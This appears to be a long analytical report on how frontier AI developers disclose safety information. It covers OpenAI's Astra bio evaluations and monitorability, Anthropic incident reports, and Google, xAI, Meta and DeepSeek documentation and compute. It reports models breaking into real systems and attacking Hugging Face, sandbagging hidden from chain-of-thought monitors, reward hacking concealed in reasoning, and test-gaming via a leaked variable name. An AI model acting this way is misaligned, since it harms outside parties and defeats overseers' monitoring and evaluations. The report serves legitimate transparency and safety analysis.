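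Some of the most useful safety information appears only after release. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. The company suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Such reports show whether the tests in a card resemble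 what models do in practice, but they depend on the company noticing the problem. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October 2026 that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website, and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

### From a virology score to a risk level

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. The standard covers six areas and is meant to let outsiders judge how rigorous a test was and how the result affected the developer's conclusion. It is well suited to assessing OpenAI's claim that Astra has High capability in biology, meaning that the model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat.

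Part of the evidence is a set of 322 virology questions from SecureBio. Each question describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. SecureBio had tested 36 virologists. Their average score was 22.1%, and the 78th percentile was 30.8%, which OpenAI rounded to 31% and used as the threshold. Astra scored 55.78%.

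| STREAM area | What OpenAI reports | What the text leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | Lab troubleshooting is a main obstacle for novices; threshold of 31% | A sample question |
| Test design and scoring | 322 questions, written and reviewed by virologists; no partial credit | The questions and answers |
| Getting the model's best performance | A general statement that OpenAI tried several methods | The prompts, tools and settings for this test |
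| Model's performance | 55.78%, or 63.11% adjusted for refusals | The number of runs |
| Human baseline | 36 experts, with their mean and 78th percentile | The conditions the experts worked under |
| Interpretation | High, as a precaution, with three of four tests above their thresholds | A rule for combining the four results |

A reader can check some of the arithmetic. OpenAI's adjusted score counts every refusal as a correct answer, so the gap of 7.33 points suggests that Astra refused about 7% of the questions. SecureBio ran the same test on a pre-release version and left out the refused questions, which gave 57.8%. Applying SecureBio's method to OpenAI's figures gives

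55.78 ÷ (100 − 7.33) ≈ 60.2%.

The two results are close, and both are far above the threshold. But an ordinary customer could not repeat the test, even with a copy of the questions, because the card doesn't include the prompts or settings, and the public version of Astra has extra filters that may block the answers.

The step from the score to the risk level is harder to check. Astra scored below the threshold on a second test, about errors in published lab protocols. It passed a third, on practical knowledge, only when refusals counted as successes. It passed a fourth outright, but OpenAI thinks the third and fourth tests may have become too easy to be informative. The rating therefore depends heavily on the virology test, and a model that beats most virologists at picking true statements will not necessarily help a novice who has never grown a virus. OpenAI calls the rating precautionary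 and accepts that laboratory studies may change it.

An unnecessary High rating mostly leads to safeguards that are stricter than necessary. A mistake about the Critical level would be more serious, because Critical covers helping experts develop new and highly dangerous threats. OpenAI judged Astra to be below Critical because it crossed none of the thresholds in four tests. In one, Astra predicted how mutations change a human protein and scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI calls that threshold preliminary and set it after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

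The newer tests use unpublished laboratory data, which keeps the answers out of the training data but also prevents outsiders from repeating the tests. OpenAI is retiring an older test partly because some interim versions of the model found a variable name, "single_true", that revealed that only one of five options was correct. As with the filtering bug in GPT-3, outsiders know about this flaw only because the developer reported it.

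### The dispute over Astra's architecture

In the week of Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used a technique called recurrent depth. A standard Transformer passes each token through a stack of layers once, while a recurrent or "looped" one passes it through the same layers several times. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that runs its 22 layers twice, which gives it the depth of a 44-layer model without adding weights.

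Looping matters for safety because it lets a model do more work before it writes anything down. Reasoning models normally work through hard problems in text, called a chain of thought, which people and other models can monitor for signs of misbehaviour. Suppose a problem takes 440 sequential steps and each layer performs one. A model with 22 layers needs 20 tokens to do the work. If it runs the layers twice per token, it needs 10 tokens, and if it runs them ten times, it needs 2. The rest of the work takes place in activations, the numbers passed between layers, which are not readable as text. Real models do not divide their work so neatly, but more depth allows more unwritten reasoning.

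Estimates of training compute also depend on how many times a model runs its layers. The calculation for GPT-3 assumed six operations per weight per token. A model that runs all its layers twice uses about twelve, so even someone who knew the number of weights and tokens would underestimate its training compute by half.

The critics included Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research. In a post quoted by Rediff, Greenblatt called the technique "the single worst development for AI security and safety to date". Greenblatt had helped investigate a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents left their assigned tasks and attacked the company Hugging Face, and said the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. Greenblatt asked OpenAI to publish more about the architecture and to let independent experts assess its effect on monitoring.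 Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

OpenAI does not mention recurrent depth in the main part of the card, but it does report in detail that Astra has become harder to monitor:

- **Unwritten reasoning:** UK AISI measured the length of competition maths problems, in minutes, that a model can solve half the time without a chain of thought. The figure was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, though AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems before.
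- **Control over written reasoning:** For chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed instructions about how to write them in 60.9% of cases, up from 16.1%. One instruction was to think about something unrelated to the question.
- **Hidden underperformance:** OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time, but Astra less than 11% of the time.

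OpenAI's staff answered the critics mostly in public posts. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of the looped design to keep the model's reasoning legible (Fortune, 2026). Pachocki also wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting" (TNW, 2026). Gizmodo reported that Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the decline to the model's greater intelligence rather than architectural changes.

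In the card itself, OpenAI makes the narrower claim that it is "quite confident" architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. But recurrent depth would probably affect unwritten reasoning most directly, and the card notes only that this ability and chain-of-thought control increased together. Korbak's explanation covers the whole decline, but outsiders cannot test it without knowing how many times Astra repeats its layers and, ideally, how a version without the repetition performs on the same tests.

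The cause of the decline affects what to expect from later models. OpenAI could remove the loops if they are responsible, but if the cause is general capability, every developer will probably face the same problem. In that case, the post *Astra is hard to monitor* warns, chain-of-thought monitoring might not last another year without active work to improve it. The post accepts that Astra uses only a little recurrence, but argues that the decline is too large for past trends in capability to fully explain.

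Because OpenAI kept details of Astra's training secret, readers of its safety disclosures learned how much harder the model was to monitor but could not check why. Pachocki's concern about a race is a reasonable argument against publishing a full recipe, since rivals might copy the design. But the basic method is already public. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, The Information compared OpenAI's approach to one that Geiping and colleagues had described in a paper the year before. Publishing the number of loops would reveal much less than a full recipe, and it would help outsiders judge how much the architecture contributed.

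Pachocki had agreed with Greenblatt's side on much of this before. TNW notes that he was one of about forty people who wrote a 2025 position paper on monitoring chains of thought, along with researchers from Redwood and several of OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI published extensive measurements and promises in the card not to accept further losses "beyond a limit", but Gizmodo points out that it has not defined that limit.

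### Which secrets do the reasons cover?

Developers have four main reasons for withholding information: competition, misuse, copying and copyright liability. Each applies to only some of the missing items. In the table, "copying" means distillation, which is training another model on the original's outputs.

| Withheld item | Competition | Misuse | Copying | Copyright liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
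| Architecture and number of weights | Yes | Weakly | No | No |
| Training compute | Yes | No | No | No |
| Training methods | Yes | Weakly | No | No |
| Names of data sources | Yes | Weakly | No | Yes |
| Size of the dataset | Yes | No | No | No |
| Dangerous test questions and exploits | No | Yes | No | No |
| Full chains of thought | Yes | Weakly | Yes | No |

Competition is the reason for withholding information that applies to the most items, and the only one that applies to training compute and dataset size. When OpenAI stopped publishing such details in 2023, its chief scientist at the time put competition first among the reasons.

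The misuse argument is strongest for attack details. OpenAI left out the names of the browser and operating system that Astra broke into, because many computers might not yet have the fixes. It also withheld its detailed biological attack scenarios from the public but shared them with selected outside experts. The argument is weaker for architecture and training methods, because a reckless developer would still need enormous amounts of compute to use them.

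Copyright liability explains why a company would not name its data sources, but not why it would withhold the total number of tokens, which doesn't reveal whose work was used.

Distillation requires only a model's answers, so hiding the architecture does little to prevent it. Hiding the full chain of thought is more effective, because detailed reasoning is valuable training material, but it also hinders safety work. UK AISI had planned to monitor Astra during its tests using the reasoning summaries that the model's ordinary interface provides, but found that up to 80% of them were missing in long simulated cyberattacks.

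## Late, short and missing reports: Google, xAI and Meta

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its system card together, but Google, xAI and Meta have sometimes documented a model weeks after its release or published only a few pages on safety. Even a thorough report, if published late, can't help customers who have already decided whether to adopt the model, or critics who wanted to object before the public had access.

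| Model | Released | Main document | Content on severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025, as "experimental" | Card in April 2025, technical report on 17 June | Tests on weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and deception |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025, as a preview | Separate safety report, November 2025 | Assessment against Google's safety framework |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 7-page card, May 2026 | New cybersecurity tests, otherwise results for Gemini 3.1 Pro |
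| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 to selected organisations, 13 October to everyone | 14-page card and 217-page safety report, October 2026 | Misuse, loss of control, alignment and outside testing |
| Grok 4 | By 17 July 2025 | Short card, 20 August 2025 | Benchmarks on biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and deception |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | Card of just over 40 pages with the same date | About 11 pages on dangerous capabilities, refusals and honesty |
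| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Model card, April 2025 | Mentions of tests on weapons and cyberattacks, with few details |
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | Safety & Preparedness Report, 2026 | Tests on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, with the case for release |

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro controversy

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental free for anyone to use on 25 March 2025 and published nothing about its safety tests. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI, compiled a timeline of what followed. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the company considered the release "experimental". Six days later, when Google was already promoting the model as its most capable yet, Fortune (2025) reported that critics said the company had broken promises it made to the US government and at an international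 summit.

The card came out in April. In May, according to Fortune, Google said that a more detailed technical report would follow once the final version of the model family was fully available. That report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated 17 June, 84 days after the first release.

Google's safety framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards, and lower alert thresholds that give early warning. In a comparison of several companies' safety tests, the Future of Life Institute notes that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the alert threshold for helping people carry out cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level. The public could use the model for weeks before Google disclosed this.

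In an open letter published by PauseAI (2025) on 29 August, 60 UK parliamentarians from several parties accused Google of a "troubling breach of trust". They included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights. The letter criticised the missing report, the card's lack of detail about outside evaluations, and Google's refusal to tell journalists whether government agencies had tested the model. It asked Google to set a timeline for publishing safety reports on future models.

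Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks", including by UK AISI. But TIME confirmed that AISI had not received access before the release. Google's statement could therefore be true and the criticism still valid, since a government test that starts after the launch can't inform the decision to launch.

### What the Seoul commitments require

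The letter relied on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), voluntary promises that the UK and South Korea announced on 21 May 2024. Google, Meta and xAI all signed. Four of the promises matter here:

- Assess a model's risks before deploying it, taking outside evaluations into account "as appropriate".
- Publish a safety framework.
- Provide public transparency about how the company carries out its promises, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit.
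- Explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks.

The commitments required companies to publish their frameworks by the next summit. They do not mention model cards and, unlike some newer US laws, set no deadline for reporting on an individual model. Google could therefore argue that publishing a report in June on a model released in March broke none of the specific terms. The critics had a stronger case on the fourth promise, because Google mentioned outside testers without naming them and would not say whether the government was involved.

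Grok 4 is a clearer failure of transparency at release. When Nolan (2025) published *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, the model was public but had no system card. xAI published one at least 34 days after the release. Meta did document Llama 4, but the Future of Life Institute found that the company mentioned expert-designed tests on chemical and biological weapons without disclosing their methods or scope. Readers therefore learn very little about the risk assessment, even if the exceptions for sensitive information justify some of the omissions.

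### "Experimental" and "preview" releases

A company that promises a full report once a model is generally available can delay the report without breaking its promise by releasing the model to everyone under a label such as "experimental" or "preview". The public got access to Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, but the technical report was not due until Google decided to call the model final.

Calling a model a preview doesn't change its risk of misuse, which depends on who can use it and what it can do. There is a reasonable argument for waiting to publish a report, since a company may keep training a preview model and a report on the first version could soon be out of date. This supports updating the report later, but it is a weak reason to publish nothing at first.

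Google itself later showed that a developer can report promptly on a preview model. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, the company evaluated Gemini 3 Pro Preview and published the results in a separate safety report. That report, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, dates from November 2025, the month the model was released. In it, Google explains that it chose the weapons scenarios it worried about using public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement, and acknowledges that estimates of harm in these scenarios are highly uncertain.

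Developers can also reduce the problem by limiting early access. When Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, it gave access first to trusted cyber defenders, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model*. Google opened the model to everyone on 13 October and explained its safety work the same day. A 13-day delay is less worrying when the public can't yet use the model, though the first users still had to rely on whatever Google told them privately.

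### Did Gemini 3.5 get a full report?

Gemini 3.5 Flash went on sale on 19 May 2026. In *Model Drop*, the newsletter handyai (2026) complained that Google had neither published a safety card nor set a date for one. Google published a card later that month, so the delay was at most 12 days.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) is seven pages long and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card for the architecture, training data, hardware, known limitations and safety policies. Google relied mainly on its tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro to assess severe risks, reasoning that 3.5 Flash was better at coding and at acting as an agent but had no meaningful new dangerous capabilities. Earlier models in the series had reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity, so Google ran further tests on 3.5 Flash in that area and found it below the critical level.

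Reusing results is sensible when two models are very similar, but outsiders can't check the similarity without seeing the comparison. The similarity is particularly hard to judge here, because coding and acting as an agent are useful skills for a cyberattack. The references can also form a chain. For example, the page for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* refers readers to the 3.5 Flash card for more on the model's limitations, and that card refers them to Gemini 3 Flash.

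The card's ordinary safety results are hard to interpret too. Google reports a change of −3.9% on text safety compared with Gemini 3 Flash and counts this as an improvement, but it doesn't give the starting rate. Unsafe answers could have fallen from 4% to 0.1%, or from 24% to 20.1%.

Google had planned a larger model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, which would have been a natural subject for a longer report. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* concludes that Google chose to develop Gemini 4 instead. Gemini 3.5 Flash did have a model card, but it was not comparable to the reports on the strongest models. Google's 217-page report in October covered a different model.

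### Gemini 4 Argon and a training error

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is a major improvement on the Gemini 2.5 Pro card. It has separate sections on independent testing for weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, the kind of information the parliamentarians had asked for. It also assesses whether AI is automating Google's own research. Google found that AI was automating some parts of the research process, but did not find that it had significantly sped up the whole process.

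Google's conclusions about Argon are less reassuring than those about earlier models. Google could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching critical levels of ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also could not rule out that the model was approaching a lower, "tracked" level of ability to evade human oversight.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task properly. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

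*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from the report. During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while the frequency of words associated with hacking in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model made 100 hacks at the start and left about 11 of them out of its reasoning. If hacks increased in line with the signs in its solutions, it would make 126 at the end and leave out about 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would see the number of mentioned hacks fall from 89 to 80 and might conclude that the training was working. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the omissions.

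Google could have left this out without changing how Argon looked, but publishing it helps other developers, who may be tempted to penalise misbehaviour they find in a model's reasoning.

Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, complains that many of the report's scores lack the context needed to interpret them and that its descriptions of safeguards are vague, apparently to protect trade secrets. Google also compares Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some tests and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, and Mowshowitz suspects it does this so that Argon always wins.

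Google has not become as open about training. In 2025 it described its data for Gemini 2.5 Pro as a "large-scale, diverse collection" of web documents, code, images, audio and video. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gave the same wording no point for explaining how the company acquires data. According to Mowshowitz, Argon's card lists the usual kinds of data sources and methods, along with the chips and software.

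### Was Grok 4.6 the first well-documented Grok?

xAI had published model cards before Grok 4.6, which Campsie and colleagues describe as the first Grok model with any kind of extensive card. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reported that earlier Grok models had been willing to help with serious crimes and vulnerable to hijacking through hidden instructions. It also described measures against both problems and rated the overall risk as low. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) followed a month later, on 19 September.

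The first Grok 4 card was short but contained safety results. The Future of Life Institute lists tests of biological and chemical knowledge, hacking, deception and persuasion, but no classification under a safety framework. Grok 4.1's documents later did well in *AI Transparency Atlas*. The claim about Grok 4.6 is therefore fair about length and range of topics, but it understates what xAI had already disclosed about safety.

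xAI had become SpaceXAI by the time it released Grok 4.6, following its acquisition by SpaceX, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). There is some doubt about when the new card appeared. Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* reported that the model had shipped without one, but SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has the release date, 12 August, on its cover. SpaceXAI may have put it online after Forkast looked. The company issued a revised version on 17 August, so any delay was no more than five days. The revision included corrected results on four tests, among them self-harm and honesty.

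SpaceXAI states that the card's main purpose is to describe what the model can do. About 21 pages cover coding, office work, engineering, AI research and search, roughly twice as many as cover safety. The card also gives some information about training that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic withhold. It describes Grok 4.6 as part of a "1.5T-scale" family, which presumably means about 1.5 trillion weights, and discloses that its training included anonymised data on how people use the coding tool Cursor.

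The safety section includes unfavourable results. Compared with Grok 4.5, the new model complied with fewer standard jailbreaks (0.04%, down from 0.73%) but did worse on another jailbreak test, StrongREJECT (3.9%, up from 1.5%). Its rate of dishonesty under pressure rose from 0.67% to 1.9%.

SpaceXAI's interpretation of the biology results is harder to follow. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on SecureBio's virology test without safeguards. OpenAI had treated a score above 31% on that test as evidence of High capability, though the two companies may have run it differently. SpaceXAI concluded that Grok 4.6 was below its own safety thresholds for dangerous knowledge, but the card does not give the threshold for this test, so readers have to look in the company's safety framework to learn why it considered such a high score acceptable.

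The card also presents automated AI research as a selling point. SpaceXAI asked an early version of Grok 4.6 to make its own chat service faster. In five hours the model tried 297 changes and proposed seven, three of which the company now uses. Google examined the same kind of work as a possible risk, because AI that speeds up its own development could become harder to control. SpaceXAI's card has no section on loss of control.

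The card names the companies that ran many of the capability benchmarks. It also reports that third-party evaluators tested an unrestricted version and confirmed the internal cybersecurity findings, but it doesn't name those evaluators. This partly meets the Seoul promise to explain how outsiders take part, though readers can't judge how independent the evaluators were.

### Meta's move from Llama to Muse Spark

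Meta's safety documentation grew as its models became less open. Anyone could download the weights of Llama 4, but Muse Spark is a closed model, as *Life After Llama* explains. Outsiders can't run their own tests on Muse Spark's weights, so they depend more on Meta's account.

Meta promised that its new Safety & Preparedness Reports would include test results, the reasons for releasing a model, and places where its evaluations fell short. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Meta judged the remaining risks acceptable for use within its Meta AI product and gave its evidence. The report comes much closer to the Seoul promise of public transparency than the Llama 4 card did.

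Meta has continued to publish long reports for later versions. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* runs to more than 110 pages and includes interviews with the model about its training and deployment. The appendices describe the test configurations, sample sizes and confidence intervals, which help other researchers judge whether a difference between two scores is meaningful.

A new way of running an existing model can also need its own assessment. Meta announced a mode called Contemplating at the April launch, in which several agents work on a problem in parallel. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* found that the mode did not change the model's risk level. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Muse Spark (Meta AI)*, the report came out on 3 June, eight weeks after the launch, while Meta was gradually introducing the mode. Some users may therefore have had the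 mode before the report was public.

Meta disclosed less about training. It claimed that its new methods could match its older model Llama 4 Maverick with "over an order of magnitude less compute", as Fortune reported in April 2026. This comparison does not show how much compute Meta used to train Muse Spark.

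## DeepSeek: detailed on training, late on safety

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company founded in 2023 by the hedge fund manager Liang Wenfeng, discloses much more about training than OpenAI or Anthropic does, and anyone can download its main models. It has published far less on safety. In the Stanford index, it earned 75% of the available points for model information but only 20% for risks. DeepSeek and a firm it paid have since published safety results, but months after the models came out.

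### What the technical reports disclose

DeepSeek's three best-known releases are V3, R1 and V4. R1 is V3 with further training, so the two have the same number of weights.

| | V3, December 2024 | R1, January 2025 | V4-Pro, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 671 billion | 671 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Weights active for each token | 37 billion | 37 billion | 49 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 14.8 trillion | Same as V3 | 33 trillion |
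| Training chips | 2,048 Nvidia H800s | 512 Nvidia H800s | No clear account |
| Chip-hours | 2.788 million | 147,000 on top of V3 | Not given |
| Cost at $2 per chip-hour | $5.576 million | $294,000 on top of V3 | Not given |
| Pretraining data | Web pages and e-books, unnamed | Same as V3 | Broad categories |
| Safety results | No section in the report | In the revised paper, September 2025 | No section in the report or model card |

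The difference between total and active weights comes from a design called mixture of experts. In an ordinary Transformer, every token passes through all the weights. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of each layer into many small networks, called experts. A router scores how well each expert suits a token, and the few with the highest scores process it, along with a shared expert that handles every token. V4-Pro has 384 experts to choose from in each layer and uses six of them per token. The computer still has to store all the weights, but it uses only a small fraction of them to process each token, about 5.5% in V3.

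The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) is detailed enough for other engineers to reuse its methods. For example, it gives the equations for DeepSeek's way of keeping the router from choosing the same experts repeatedly and leaving the rest underused. The usual remedy is to penalise the model for uneven use, which can make it worse at its main task. DeepSeek instead adds a small positive or negative bias to each expert's score in the router. After every training step, it lowers the bias if the expert was overloaded and raises it if the expert was underused.

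It also describes the stages of training. After pretraining, DeepSeek extended the length of text V3 could handle to 32,000 tokens and then to 128,000. In post-training, the company trained V3 on example answers, used reinforcement learning, and transferred some reasoning ability from an R1-series model.

### Calculating V3's compute and cost

The rule used for GPT-3 also gives an estimate of V3's training compute, except that only the active weights count:

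6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This is about ten times GPT-3's total. The calculation has to use only the active weights, because using all 671 billion would give 6 × 10²⁵, which is 18 times too high. The rule is still approximate. For example, it leaves out some of the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text.

The chip-hours allow a rough check of DeepSeek's figures. Finishing pretraining in 2.664 million chip-hours would require each H800 to average around 340 trillion operations per second. If the chip couldn't run that fast, at least one of the figures would have to be wrong. But the check would miss a fairly large error. If DeepSeek had left out a third of the hours, the true speed would have been about 230 trillion, and outsiders don't know DeepSeek's efficiency well enough to rule out that speed.

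The famous cost figure comes from the same chip-hours and an assumed rental price of $2 per hour.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek describes the cluster as its own, so the $2 hourly rate is an estimate of the value of chip time, not a price it paid. At $3 per hour, the same training would cost $8.4 million. DeepSeek states that the total excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The total also excludes salaries and the cost of data, because it counts only chip time.

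The $5.6 million is therefore roughly the cost of renting the chips for one successful run, for someone who already had the training method and data. It helps readers judge how efficient DeepSeek's methods are. But it is not the total DeepSeek spent developing V3, and comparing it with another company's whole research budget would be misleading.

### The R1 paper in peer review

DeepSeek began building its reasoning model R1 with an experimental version, R1-Zero, that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program checked them against the correct result. The training algorithm then made the model more likely to produce the answers that scored above the group's average. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

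R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning, and then trained it on about 800,000 more examples. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

DeepSeek released R1 and a paper about it in January 2025. A peer-reviewed version of the paper appeared in Nature in September. According to *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, this made R1 the first widely recognised large language model to go through formal peer review.

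In response to the referees' comments, DeepSeek toned down language that made the model sound human and clarified technical details, including the kinds of training data and the model's safety, Gibney reported in Nature (*Secrets of DeepSeek AI model revealed in landmark paper*). The revised *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) still presents an "aha moment" in which the model stops to rethink a problem. But DeepSeek now warns that the first-person style of R1's reasoning is largely its engineers' choice, and that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

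**Cost.** The revised paper puts the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, again at $2 per chip-hour. Readers can check the largest item, R1-Zero, which used 512 chips for about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 chip-hours. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of Gibney's article, states in its subtitle that DeepSeek made the model for $300,000, which is easy to misread because R1 was built from V3. Together, V3 and R1 cost about $5.9 million in chip time, excluding preparatory experiments on a smaller model, which DeepSeek ran on different chips.

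**Data.** DeepSeek states that V3's pretraining data came entirely from ordinary web pages and e-books. It did not deliberately add text written by AI models, but some of the web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and V3 may have learned from them indirectly. Scientific American reported that DeepSeek's researchers denied accusations of copying its American rivals, but outsiders can't test the denial without the data.

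The paper is more specific about post-training. It breaks the 800,000 examples down by subject, with about 395,000 in mathematics and 211,000 in programming. It also names two programming-contest sites, Codeforces and AtCoder, as sources of problems. DeepSeek does not name any of the websites or books used in pretraining.

DeepSeek tested R1 on public and in-house safety benchmarks, in several languages and against jailbreaks. It rated R1 alone as moderately safe, about as safe as the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and rated it safer when run with a separate "risk control system". DeepSeek also acknowledged that jailbreaks can make R1 give dangerous instructions, that better reasoning can make those instructions more workable, and that further training can weaken a public model's protections.

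These are useful admissions, but they came eight months after anyone could download R1. Google's full report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came 84 days after that model became available. The delay also matters more for an open model, because if testing reveals a serious problem, DeepSeek can fix its own service but not the copies people have already downloaded. Those copies also lack the risk control system unless the people running them add one.

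Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Gibney that peer review helps verify a model's validity and usefulness, and that other companies should submit their models to it. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a commentary in the journal Discover Artificial Intelligence, objects that the training data is still opaque, the work is hard to reproduce and the safety evaluations are limited. Both views are reasonable. The referees got DeepSeek to explain more than it had at first, but readers still have to take its description of the data on trust.

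### V4: more engineering, less accounting

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, in a large version called Pro and a smaller one called Flash. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the number of layers, the learning rates, the batch sizes and the schedule for lengthening the training texts from about 4,000 tokens to a million. It also describes an unusual form of post-training, in which DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and programming, then trained a single model to match the outputs of more than ten of them.

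DeepSeek is frank about what went wrong in training. V3's training had been stable throughout, but V4's had sudden jumps in the error rate. Going back to an earlier point in training helped only for a while. DeepSeek found and published two remedies that worked, though it admits it doesn't fully understand why. Like Google's account of its training error, this disclosure can save other developers from repeating an expensive failure.

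Like Gensyn with its much smaller model, DeepSeek wrote software that performs the arithmetic in a fixed order, mainly for debugging. The fixed order could in principle also let an auditor replay part of V4's training, but the auditor would need the training data, which DeepSeek has not released.

The compute estimate works for V4 too:

- **V4-Pro:** 6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP
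- **V4-Flash:** 6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (32 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Pro took about three times as much pretraining compute as V3. Flash took about a quarter less than V3, yet DeepSeek reports that before post-training it already beat V3.2, an updated V3, on most benchmarks. These estimates leave out post-training. This hardly mattered for V3, where post-training made up only 0.2% of chip-hours, but for V4 DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models and does not give the hours. The pretraining figures are therefore best read as minimums for total training compute.

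The cost of pretraining V4-Pro is harder to estimate because DeepSeek does not make clear which chips it used. The report mentions Nvidia and Huawei hardware, but only as platforms on which DeepSeek tested a method for making the experts run faster. If V4-Pro had run on H800s as efficiently as V3 did, its pretraining would have taken about 7.9 million chip-hours and cost about $15.7 million at $2 per chip-hour.

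Others have filled the gap with conflicting accounts of which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. AI Central's *The Middle Kingdom Moves* (2026) states that it used Chinese chips from Huawei and Cambricon. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) concludes that the company probably still relied on Nvidia. It also cites Chinese press reports that an attempt to move training to Huawei's chips had delayed the model, and that a training run had failed in mid-2025.

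ChinaTalk's account is more convincing. Both articles mention Huawei's announcement on launch day that its systems supported V4, but running a finished model on Huawei's chips does not mean that DeepSeek trained it on them. DeepSeek could have settled the question with one sentence in its report. The answer matters beyond the company because training a model this large without Nvidia would suggest that US limits on chip exports are less effective than their supporters hope.

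The account of V4's data is also vague. DeepSeek started from V3's data and added more languages, more long documents such as scientific papers, and material on how AI agents carry out tasks. It filtered out mass-produced web text, since models can get worse when they learn from other models' output. The model card from DeepSeek (2026) divides the pretraining data into "public" and "licensed" but doesn't name any websites, publishers or data suppliers. According to the card, a small part of the post-training data may come from users' input, after DeepSeek has removed identifying details.

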